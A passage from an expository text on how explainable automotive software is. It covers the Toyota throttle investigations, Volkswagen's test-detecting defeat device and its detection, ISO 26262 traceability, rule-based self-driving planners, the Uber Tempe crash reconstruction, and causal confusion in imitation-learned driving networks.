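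Barr accepted that no one could identify the specific defect with certainty, and argued by elimination. Inspectors had found no mechanical fault, photographs showed no trapped pedal, and a witness described the driver as alert and using the brakes. Barr concluded that the death of Task X was more likely than not.

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from what each team had to work with and what it had to decide.

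| | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the code | About 4 months | About 18 months |
| Code of the monitoring chip | Did not have it | Reviewed it |
| Error correction in the main processor's memory | Believed it was present | Found it was absent |
| Peak stack use | 41%, from Toyota | 94%, before recursion |
| Question | Can a defect be shown to open the throttle in ordinary use? | What most likely caused this crash? |

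Barr's findings weaken NASA's reassurance about the fail-safes, since NASA had relied on protections that Barr found were missing. They are much weaker evidence of how often the failure happened on the road. Barr was a paid witness for one side, and the vehicle tests did not measure how often tasks stop, only what happens after one does. NASA had also found no general rise in complaints when Toyota introduced the electronic throttle, though complaints did rise with publicity. All of this is consistent with a rare software failure, and also with many drivers pressing the wrong pedal.

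Exhaustive testing could not have settled the matter, because 24 tasks that can each be running or stopped have 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, combinations, even before accounting for different car speeds and pedal positions.

### Volkswagen's defeat device

The designers of Volkswagen's diesel software intended what it did and hid its purpose from regulators, whereas Toyota's engineers had not intended the behaviour in dispute. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device, a mechanism that weakens emission controls in normal driving. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

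Regulators measured emissions with the car's wheels turning on rollers while a driver followed a published schedule of speeds. Software that detected the schedule could keep the exhaust clean during the test. General Motors had used a simpler signal in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Testers left the air conditioning off, so if it was on, no test was under way and the software could use a richer fuel mixture.

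Contag and colleagues reconstructed Volkswagen's method from the engine controller's firmware (the software stored in the device) and its function sheets. Bosch, which made the controller and wrote its code, used these sheets to document each function as a block diagram with named inputs, outputs and adjustable constants. Carmakers set the constants for each model. The researchers got the sheets from websites for people who modify their engines, and checked key parts against the firmware.

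The test detector appears in the sheets as the "customer-specific acoustic condition". Its output is 1 when the car may be under test and 0 in normal driving. It switches to 1 when the engine starts if the coolant, fuel and oil are between −50 and 140 °C and the air pressure is at least 795 hectopascals. Almost any start meets these limits, so the output is almost always 1 at first and stays there until something rules out a test.

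From 2007 the main evidence against a test was the distance the car had covered. For each test schedule i, the firmware stored a lower curve Lᵢ and an upper curve Uᵢ, each made of a few points joined by straight lines. A schedule remained possible only while

Lᵢ(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ Uᵢ(t)

had held at every moment so far. Here d is the distance driven, and t is the time since the car first exceeded a set speed. Once the car strayed outside a pair of curves, the software permanently ruled out that schedule for the trip. When it had ruled out all of them, up to seven in the versions from 2009, the output changed to 0.

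The main US city test, for example, covers 17.8 kilometres in 1,877 seconds. A car on a motorway at 100 kilometres per hour would cover 52 kilometres in that time, so it would leave the curves long before the end. A car that happened to match a test schedule on an ordinary road would stay in its clean mode, but this did not harm Volkswagen.

The output then selected between two sets of engine settings, which included how much exhaust gas the engine recirculated. Recirculation cuts nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the particulate filter. According to New York's legal complaint, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles under normal load, while Volkswagen had to meet a standard of 120,000. The block diagram shows in full how the software selected the settings, but an investigator has to look elsewhere for the purpose, especially when the designers have labelled a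 test detector as an acoustic function.

Fiat's 500X had a cruder device. For the first 1,600 seconds after the engine started, about the length of a standard test, one set of rules could trigger cleaning of the catalyst that traps nitrogen oxides. After that, only a second set could, and it did so less often. Bosch's sheet for this car labelled the two sets "homologation", meaning official approval, and "real driving".

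To look for Volkswagen's device on a larger scale, Contag and colleagues wrote a program called CurveDiff. It works through firmware in four steps:

1. It translates the machine code into a form in which each variable receives a value only once, so that the program can follow values from place to place.
2. It finds every use of the standard routine that reads a value off a curve.
3. It pairs uses that take the same time as input, read different curves, and feed a check on whether one quantity lies between the two results.
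4. It compares the paired curves with known test schedules.

CurveDiff found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 firmware images. In at least 268 of these, the acoustic condition could affect exhaust recirculation, and in 247 the stored settings showed that it did. A detection does not prove a violation, and the program would miss a timer like Fiat's. Four images from December 2014 also checked the steering angle, a check Volkswagen added after California's regulator had begun investigating its cars.

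### Explainable in principle and explained to someone

A system is explainable in principle if its design and code contain enough for an engineer to trace an output to its cause. It is explained to a particular person only if they can get the code, have the skill and time to read it, and know what inputs the system received. Volkswagen's detector was explainable in principle from the day Bosch drew the diagram, but regulators who saw only tailpipe measurements had no explanation of it for years.

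Fixed software was much easier to explain with access to its code. In *A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate* (2015), Felix Domke describes buying an engine controller similar to the one in Domke's own Volkswagen on eBay for about 150 euros, extracting its code, and finding the exact conditions that switched the car's exhaust treatment. Domke then ran a kind of counterfactual test on rollers. The car injected its exhaust-cleaning fluid while it followed the European test schedule and stopped injecting it as soon as the car departed from the schedule. Domke could not say how much fluid the car used in other conditions on the road.

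Domke also found that the rev counter showed a perfectly steady idle while the engine speed wavered, because the software smoothed the reading. The smoothing is harmless, but it gives the driver a plausible reading that is not faithful to the engine's actual speed.

A Toyota engineer testified that the company itself did not receive the source code of the Camry's monitoring chip. NASA's engineers could read the main code only on premises controlled by Toyota, and the government published their findings with passages blacked out. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how it and NASA had reached their conclusions.

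### ISO 26262 and the documented trace

The car industry responded to the growth of safety-critical software mainly with ISO 26262, an international standard published in 2011 that aims to prevent electrical and electronic malfunctions from hurting people. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong in each driving situation. They rate each hazard by its severity (S, 0 to 3), how often the situation arises (E, 0 to 4), and how hard it would be for people to avoid harm (C, 0 to 3).

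The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A, the least demanding, to D. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum gives the same level as the standard's table: 7 is A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. For sums below 7, ordinary quality control is enough.

Suppose a throttle stays wide open in traffic. An analyst might rate the hazard S3 for severity, because people could die, and E4 for exposure, because driving in traffic is common. The controllability rating depends on how many drivers can stop the car with the brakes. If at least 90 percent can, the rating is C2 and the total is 9, which gives integrity level C. If fewer can, the rating is C3 and the level is D. NHTSA had shown that a six-cylinder Camry traveling at up to 30 mph with the throttle partly open and no power assistance would slow at 0.25 g if the driver pushed the brake with 112 pounds of force. The integrity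 level therefore depends on the analyst's judgement of whether frightened drivers would push that hard.

Development then follows the V model. Down the left side of the V, engineers turn safety goals into system requirements, software requirements, a design and finally code. Up the right side, they test the individual pieces of code, then the combined software, then the vehicle, each against the matching level on the left. Traceability means that the documents link every step. With an invented time limit, one chain might read:

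- **Hazard:** the throttle stays open while the driver brakes.
- **Requirement:** engine power falls to idle within half a second of braking.
- **Design:** a separate chip compares the brake signal with the throttle position.
- **Code:** a named function on that chip makes the comparison.
- **Test:** engineers stop the throttle task with the brake already pressed, and time the response.

Engineers and others can follow the chain up to the hazard to learn why the function exists, or down to the code when a test fails. The standard's guidance for levels C and D also discourages recursion and unjustified global variables, two of the features that had slowed NASA's engineers. Because every chain starts with a written requirement, engineers later disputed whether the method could be applied to trained models.

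A complete trace would not have shown what happened in Bookout's car, since it documents the design and not the events of a particular drive. It would not have exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating either, because ISO 26262 does not cover emissions and a detector that passes every test against its own requirement looks like sound engineering. The manufacturer also keeps the documents. Barr's team was able to read Toyota's code because people had sued, and they read it in a secure room in Maryland under confidentiality agreements.

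## Self-driving software made of named modules, 1980s to 2018

Cruise control and anti-lock brakes left the driver to watch for lanes, pedestrians and other cars. Software that takes over these tasks needs many more inputs, and for about three decades most engineers kept it understandable by building it as a modular stack. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of lanes and objects. Prediction estimates where the objects will go, planning chooses a path, and control turns that path into steering and pedal commands. The quantities passed between modules have names and units, so an engineer who wants to know why the car braked can check them at each step.

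Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the Bundeswehr University Munich, built an early example, a van called VaMoRs. In 1987 it drove itself at up to 96 kilometres per hour on an empty stretch of autobahn. Its software kept track of a few numbers, such as the curvature of the road and the van's sideways distance from the lane centre. It repeatedly predicted where the lane edges should appear in the camera image, measured where they did appear, and used the difference to correct the numbers. A control law then set the steering from these numbers, so an engineer could explain a turn of the wheel by how many centimetres the van was from the lane centre. In 1995 a Mercedes saloon from the same group controlled itself for about 95 percent of a trip from Munich to Denmark, with a safety driver at the wheel.

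### Named behaviours in Boss and Junior

In November 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Urban Challenge on a former air base in California. Eleven driverless cars shared the 85-kilometre course with about 50 human-driven cars. Boss, a Chevrolet Tahoe that Carnegie Mellon University developed with General Motors and other companies, won in 4 hours and 10 minutes. Stanford University's Junior finished about 19 minutes later.

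*Autonomous Driving in Urban Environments* (Urmson, Anhalt and colleagues, 2008) describes three layers of planning in Boss. A mission planner chose the streets, a behavioural layer decided when to change lanes and whose turn it was at a junction, and a motion planner chose the exact path. The behavioural layer had separate components for roads and junctions, named for their jobs. On a road, for example, the "distance keeper" set the gap to the car in front, and the "merge planner" worked out whether a lane change was possible.

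Junior used a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed set of named states and moves to another when a written condition holds. It had states for driving forward, waiting at a stop sign and crossing a junction, and one called "stop for cheaters" for when another car went out of turn. Kurt and Özgüner's *Hybrid State System Development for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Urban Scenarios* describes Ohio State University's car, which also used a state machine to make decisions, with a continuous controller underneath to carry them out.

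At a four-way stop, Boss recorded when each car's front bumper entered a small area behind its stop line, and the earliest arrival went first. To settle near-ties, the software treated cars on the right as if they had arrived half a second earlier. Boss therefore waited if it arrived 0.3 seconds before a car on its right, but went first if it arrived 0.6 seconds before.

Pulling out across moving traffic required a calculation:

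T_required = T_action + T_delay + T_spacing

T_action is the time Boss needs to cross from a standstill, T_delay is the longest delay in its own systems, and T_spacing is a safety margin. Their sum is the required time. Boss calculated each approaching car's arrival time by dividing its distance by its speed, with an allowance for measurement error. It went only if every arrival time stayed above the required time for a full second. Suppose the three terms are 4, 0.5 and 1 seconds, so the required time is 5.5 seconds. A car 60 metres away at 12 metres per second arrives in 5 seconds, so Boss waits. At 10 metres per second, the same car would take 6 seconds, and Boss could go if the arrival time had already been above 5.5 seconds for a full second.

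### Choosing a path by its cost

To follow a lane, Boss's motion planner placed target points a fixed distance ahead, at different sideways offsets from the lane centre. It computed a smooth and a sharp trajectory to each point, scored them all on measures such as closeness to obstacles and distance from the centre line, and drove the best one. Planners of this kind commonly multiply each measure cᵢ by a weight wᵢ and choose the option with the lowest total:

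J = Σ wᵢcᵢ

The same arithmetic can choose between lanes. Here a car comes up behind a slow lorry on a three-lane road, with invented weights:

| Cost | Stay behind the lorry | Move left | Move right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay, 1 per second lost | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| Tight gap, 0.5 per metre short of 30 metres | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Lane change, 4 each | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 9 | 10 |

The car moves left because a 12-second delay carries a larger penalty than a lane change into a gap 10 metres short. If the lorry were faster and the delay only 8 seconds, the car would stay in its lane.

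The answer also depends on the weights. If the engineers doubled the weight of a lane change from 4 to 8, the totals would be 12, 13 and 14, and the car would stay behind the lorry. A weight of 4 means that one lane change is as bad as four seconds of delay, and no law or physical fact establishes that ratio. Engineers adjust such numbers until the car drives acceptably in tests, much as they did with the thresholds for anti-lock brakes. In one of Boss's qualifying runs, overcautious settings made the motion planner reject the space beside two parked cars, although Boss could have passed them.

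### Replaying the logs

Boss's software could record the messages passed between its modules, with the time of each. Engineers could later replay a recording through the same modules, which processed it like live sensor data. This was an improvement on the Camry, whose software left no trace of its state before an incident.

In another qualifying run, Boss stopped at a corner for about 20 seconds and then crossed the centre line. The replay showed that the software had predicted that other cars would enter Boss's lane, leaving too little room beside a concrete barrier. The team traced this prediction to a correctable mistake in its own digital map, where it had drawn the inner lanes incorrectly. Boss used that part of the map only to predict how other cars would move, not to steer.

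Other incidents came from combinations of rules. Boss once backed off a kerb and raised a cloud of dust. Its sensors registered the dust as one obstacle and an overhanging branch behind the car as another. The dust obstacle should have disappeared when the dust settled, but it lay on the edge of the car's blind spot, where a special rule prevented the software from clearing obstacles. Boss turned its wheels back and forth for about a minute until it had moved enough for the sensors to check the spot again.

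The car got stuck after a cloud of dust because it would neither clear an obstacle that its sensors could no longer see nor drive into one. Both rules were sensible, and nobody had decided that together they should leave the car stuck. The team could explain the behaviour afterwards from the logs, but predicting it would have required working through a huge number of combinations. The team tested more than 250 driving scenarios, and Urmson and colleagues knew of no formal method that could establish that such a car would behave correctly in the world.

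### A following distance with a proof

Another approach is to write a few rules and prove that a car that obeys them will not cause a crash. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They pointed out that ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a car that works properly can still crash because of a bad driving decision. They argued that test mileage could not replace a proof, because showing that a car causes at most one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and engineers would have to start again after any change to the planning code. They also wanted a readable model because "if an autonomous vehicle kills someone, we need to know the reason".

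RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Do not hit someone from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way if others don't give it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule gives a minimum distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

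- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a_accel is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b_min is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b_max is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake.

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a_accel, b_min and b_max are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 10.4 metres before it brakes and 57.8 metres while braking from 21.5 metres per second. The front car needs 25 metres to stop. The minimum distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

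The proof covers the worst case that the assumptions allow. The front car brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car speeds up for its half-second response time and then brakes at b_min, the gentlest braking the rule permits. Because the front car brakes harder, the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped, so if a gap remains when they stop, they never touched. Whenever the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must brake by at least b_min after its response time and continue until the gap is safe again. The rear car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and applies the strictest, so an engineer can identify which car made it brake.

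The minimum distance depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at 8 metres per second squared instead of 4, the minimum falls to about 14 metres. If no limit is assumed on how hard the front car can brake, it rises to 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because overcautious values would obstruct traffic and lax ones would make the proof irrelevant to real roads.

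Computer scientists have since checked part of the model by machine. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, software that verifies each step of a proof, to show that cars obeying RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that Mobileye described the cars' motion in equations but did not put the rules themselves into formal logic, so nobody could derive what they jointly imply. The paper supplies a logic of obligations and permissions for this purpose. RSS does not depend on how a car chooses its path, so engineers can also use it to check a trained planner.

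### Ranked rules in place of weights

A rulebook removes many of the weights by ranking the rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe the method, which they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). Each rule scores how badly a trajectory breaks it, with 0 for full compliance. If the rules have a strict order, the planner keeps the trajectories that do best on the top rule, then compares those on the next, and so on.

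In one of their examples, an obstacle blocks part of the lane and the car has four options:

| Rule | A: stay behind it | B: pass within the lane | C: cross the lane boundary | D: cross it on a longer path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not get blocked | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep clear of the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take a short path | shortest | second | third | longest |

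With the rules in this order, the first eliminates A, the second eliminates B, and C is chosen on path length. If lane keeping ranked above clearance, the car would take B. In the original order, the explanation for crossing the line is that clearance outranks lane keeping. However short B is, its length cannot compensate for breaking a higher rule, although it could in a weighted sum.

Censi and colleagues also tested the planner on an unavoidable crash. They had it register two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both approaching slowly while the car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down before impact. When they ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding other collisions, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming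 the wrong way. The ranking makes the choice easy to understand, but someone has to justify the ranking, and Censi and colleagues think public debate should settle such priorities.

Rules of equal rank still need weights. In another test, the planner multiplied a penalty for turning by a constant and added it to a penalty for changing lanes near a junction, and the choice of constant changed the path. The number of rules is also a difficulty. The company's cars used about 15, while Censi and colleagues estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

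### The Tempe crash

RSS and rulebooks both depend on the car having already identified what is around it. Boss also used a readable rule to identify vehicles. It counted an object as a vehicle if the object had recently moved and was in a lane or car park, so it would wait as long behind a barrel as behind a stopped car. The Urban Challenge had no pedestrians or traffic lights. For city streets, developers turned to trained networks, which recognised objects much better than written rules did. That advantage does not necessarily extend to every part of driving.

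On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the system's recorded data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

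Uber's system labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on the label, such as continuing along the lane. When the label changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
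|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the Volvo |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's lane, on a collision course |

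Herzberg was crossing from left to right, but the system never predicted that she would. When its label for her changed, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or bicycle there usually would. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the planner produced a path around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was in the way of that path too, and the system registered an emergency.

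Uber had defined an emergency as one that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. Uber told the NTSB it was concerned that false alarms could cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. After the one-second delay, the system would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision. With 0.2 seconds left it could not, so it sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph.

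The suppression was only part of the cause. At the permitted rate, braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum, longer than the time left. Even if it had begun at once, it would have slowed the car by only about 8 mph before impact. Because the predictions over the previous four seconds were wrong, most of the time for stopping had already passed.

Two safeguards could have made up for this. The first was Volvo's emergency braking, which was off because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brake module had no way to prioritize commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 versions of Herzberg's movements and assuming ideal sensors. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The second safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up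 about a second before the impact. NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

### Where the reconstruction stopped

The design documents and the recorded data together answer a series of questions about the car's behaviour, up to a point.

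| Question | Cause |
|---|---|
| Why did the car not brake hard? | The one-second suppression, then the rule against hard braking that would only soften a crash |
| Why did the emergency begin so late? | The earlier predictions did not put Herzberg on a collision course |
| Why were the predictions wrong? | Label changes discarded her earlier positions, and pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk |
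| Why did the labels change? | Not established |

The NTSB writes that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The missing crosswalk explains why the system would not have given her the goal of crossing. It does little to explain the labels the system gave her, because the NTSB also writes that the system could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but assigned them no goal.

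The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms, but by 2018 such a classifier was usually a trained network. A log of the network can contain the sensor data, the label and perhaps a score for each alternative, but no written rule for getting from the data to "bicycle". A plausible explanation is that the bicycle beside Herzberg made her shape hard to classify. A counterfactual test would remove the bicycle from the recorded data and check whether the classifier settled on "pedestrian", but the NTSB reports no such test. Even a positive result would give only a shallow explanation, like the explanation that a Toyota braked because of a steel plate in the road.

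Uber could repair the system without knowing why the classifier had mislabeled Herzberg, because it could change the written rules around the classifier. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and no longer suppressed braking. When Uber ran the crash data through a version from September 2018, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. However, NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that this version included other changes. The simulation therefore does not show which change would have saved her, or why the classifier now labeled her correctly.

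A better planning rule would still have needed correct inputs. RSS requires the position and velocity of other road users, but each time Uber's system changed Herzberg's label, it could no longer use her earlier positions to work out how she was moving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent sensing systems be able to detect any object, so that one can make up for the other's mistakes. This should make wrong inputs rarer, but when both systems rely on trained networks and both fail, an investigator has two unexplained outputs.

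## How learned control lost the property, 1989 to 2020

In Uber's car, perception software labelled objects, and written rules decided how to respond to them. Other engineers had been training networks to make that decision too. An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a steering command or a trajectory, so an investigator has no written planning rule to look up.

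### Two networks that steered

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* (1989) describes an early example, a neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. Its 1,217 inputs were a 30-by-32 grid of brightness values from a video camera, an 8-by-32 grid of distances from a laser range finder, and one number recording whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. Each of 29 hidden units multiplied every input by a separate weight, added the results and passed the sum through a fixed curve. The output units did the same with the 29 hidden values. Forty-five of them represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right, and the van took the direction with the highest value. The network had about 36,600 weights.

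Pomerleau trained ALVINN on 1,200 artificial road images, each paired with the correct direction. After half an hour of training, it could follow a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second in sunny autumn weather. Colleagues had spent many months writing and tuning conventional software that performed similarly, although it drove twice as fast on a quicker computer. A later version of ALVINN learned from a human driver in under five minutes, according to *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*.

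The chip maker NVIDIA returned to the idea with far more data and computing power. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network, later named PilotNet, that steers from one front camera. Its first layer rescales the image by a fixed rule. Five convolutional layers then slide small grids of weights, 5 by 5 or 3 by 3, across the previous layer's output. Three more layers, connected like ALVINN's, reduce the result to a single number, 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. The engineers used 1/r because it is zero on a straight road, where r would be infinite.

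PilotNet learned from about 72 hours of driving, most of it in New Jersey. Careful drivers seldom show how to recover from a mistake, so a network trained only on recordings of good driving would let the car slowly drift off the road. The engineers added views from two side cameras and paired each view with a steering command that would return the car to the correct position within two seconds. Excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another, PilotNet steered about 98 percent of the time on a typical local drive.

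### The imitation loss

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded driving. PilotNet's loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the squared error described earlier, averaged over N recorded frames:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ (π_θ(oᵢ) − aᵢ)²

Suppose the driver takes a bend with a radius of 50 metres, so that the recorded command aᵢ is 0.020, and the network's output π_θ(oᵢ) for that image is 0.015, a radius of 67 metres. The frame adds 0.005², or 0.000025, to the sum. The training software then works out how L would change with a tiny change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers L:

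θ ← θ − η·∂L/∂θ

Here η is a small step size. The software repeats the step over the recorded frames until the error stops falling.

Each aᵢ is the driver's recorded action, and L has no term for the driver's reasons. Two sets of weights that give the same commands on the recorded frames have the same loss, even if they depend on different features of the image. The loss is also an average, so a situation that appears in ten frames in a million hardly affects it unless the error there is very large.

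### The four conditions after training

In a system explainable by construction, each part has a known function. ALVINN was small enough for Pomerleau to draw each hidden unit's weights as a picture and look for its function afterwards. One unit responded to a road on the left of the image and pushed the output towards a sharp left turn. Another responded to any of three road positions, which Pomerleau inferred from its connections to the steering units because he could not tell from its camera weights. The units' functions were very different when the artificial roads in the training images varied in width, and a typical unit then responded only to the road's left edge. PilotNet has thousands of internal values, and its engineers could not clearly separate the part that finds the road from the part that steers.

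The second condition is that the quantities passing between parts have names and units. PilotNet takes in pixel brightness and outputs a curvature, but the numbers in between have no names or units. All the arithmetic can still be inspected. A single image involves about 27 million connections, so someone checking one multiplication a second, eight hours every working day, would need nearly four years. This would confirm that the output was 0.015, but it wouldn't show whether the kerb, the lane marking or a shadow caused it.

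Training also replaces the written specification with examples. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that under the standard, engineers should specify a component's behaviour completely and check each stage of the design against that specification. A training set covers only some of the possible inputs and may leave out the dangerous ones, which tend to be rare. Engineers cannot write a complete rule for what a pedestrian looks like. They can still write a requirement such as "identify pedestrians" and trace it to a hazard, and they can use partial rules, such as that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, to catch false detections.

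The remaining question is whether engineers can trace a fault to a part. Honda's engineers found the faulty step in their braking software and rewrote it. If PilotNet steers badly under a bridge, engineers can collect more recordings of bridges and retrain it, but retraining adjusts every weight at once. Salay and colleagues warn that a network's internal structure "can change arbitrarily" after retraining on slightly different data, and that even the same data can produce a different network. Engineers would then have to repeat their tests and any analysis of what a group of weights does.

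### How much of ISO 26262 still applied

Salay and colleagues also went through the 34 techniques that ISO 26262 lists for individual software units. About 40 percent, or roughly 14, do not apply to a trained component. The rest apply as they stand or after adaptation. Testing values at the edge of the permitted range works on any component, because the tester does not need to look inside it. A walk-through, in which reviewers read the code together, would need adapting. The rule against using one variable name for several things has no equivalent in a network.

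The 40 percent figure somewhat overstates the effect of opacity, since Salay and colleagues found that the standard favours languages such as C and would also fit some other hand-written software badly. But their count assumes that people still write the architecture and use training only within individual units. An end-to-end model has no separate units to which the techniques could apply, and Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard not encourage such models.

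In a longer study, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), two of the same researchers, Salay and Czarnecki, separated the effect of a missing specification from that of an unreadable implementation. They calculated what share of the standard's methods would still apply in each case, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. Verification here means checking a design or its code against the requirements, and testing means running the code.

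| | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 26% | 97% |

When a component is unreadable, engineers therefore lose most of their ways of checking the design but almost none of their tests. They give no figure for a component that lacks both, as networks trained on camera images usually do. Tools for looking inside networks had not solved this problem by 2020. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, some of them at NVIDIA, observed in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) that designers used such tools mainly to improve a network's structure and training, and seldom to support a safety assessment.

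### Causal confusion

Relying heavily on testing is risky because a policy can pass a test on recorded data for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical car whose camera sees both the road and a dashboard lamp that lights whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on the recordings may learn to brake when the lamp is lit, even though the lamp is an effect of braking.

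Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 frames, taken ten times a second, and include ten three-second stops for pedestrians. Policy A brakes if there is a pedestrian ahead, and policy B brakes if the lamp is lit.

| Pedestrian ahead | Lamp | Recorded frames | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Off | 9,700 | Drives on | Drives on |
| Yes | Lit | 300 | Brakes | Brakes |
| Yes | Off | 0 | Brakes | Drives on |
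| No | Lit | 0 | Drives on | Brakes |

Both policies match the driver in every recorded frame, so both have a loss of zero. They also match on any new recordings of the same driver, so testing on held-out data does not expose the fault. They behave differently on the road, when a pedestrian steps out and nobody has braked yet. The lamp is off, so policy B keeps driving, and the lamp stays off because policy B doesn't brake. If something else lights the lamp, policy B brakes even on an empty road, and its braking keeps the lamp lit.

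A more realistic lamp might light one frame late. Policy B would then be wrong in the first frame of every stop, when the driver starts to brake. That is ten frames out of 10,000, so the policy would still agree with the driver 99.9 percent of the time.

If policy B were written as code, a reviewer would read "if the lamp is lit, brake" and reject it within seconds. Because it is a trained network, an engineer needs a counterfactual test. If the engineer edits the pedestrian out of a recorded stop but leaves the lamp lit, policy A releases the brake and policy B keeps braking. But engineers will discover this only if they already suspect the lamp or happen to edit the right part of the image.

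De Haan and colleagues deliberately produced the fault in two standard control tasks and three Atari video games. One group of policies could see the previous action, for example as a small digit printed on the game screen, and a comparison group could not. The networks and demonstrations were otherwise identical. Every policy predicted the expert's actions in held-back data almost perfectly, but the policies that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the comparison group, or never did. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the comparison group but played worse.

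De Haan and colleagues reinterpret results by Wang and others, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past positions.

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-back data (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

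The policy with access to history predicted the driver better, but it drove about half as far and collided nearly twice as often as the policy without it. Causal confusion would produce this pattern, though the collision counts varied widely. The evidence is also less direct than in the Atari games, because the comparison shows that the history made the driving worse but not what the policy used it for.

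Pomerleau had already guarded against a shortcut of this kind in 1989. One of ALVINN's inputs indicated whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and a matching output indicated the same for the current image. The two values are nearly always the same, so ALVINN could have copied the input to the output without using the picture. To prevent this, Pomerleau fed random values into that input early in training, but such a remedy works only for a shortcut that somebody has foreseen.

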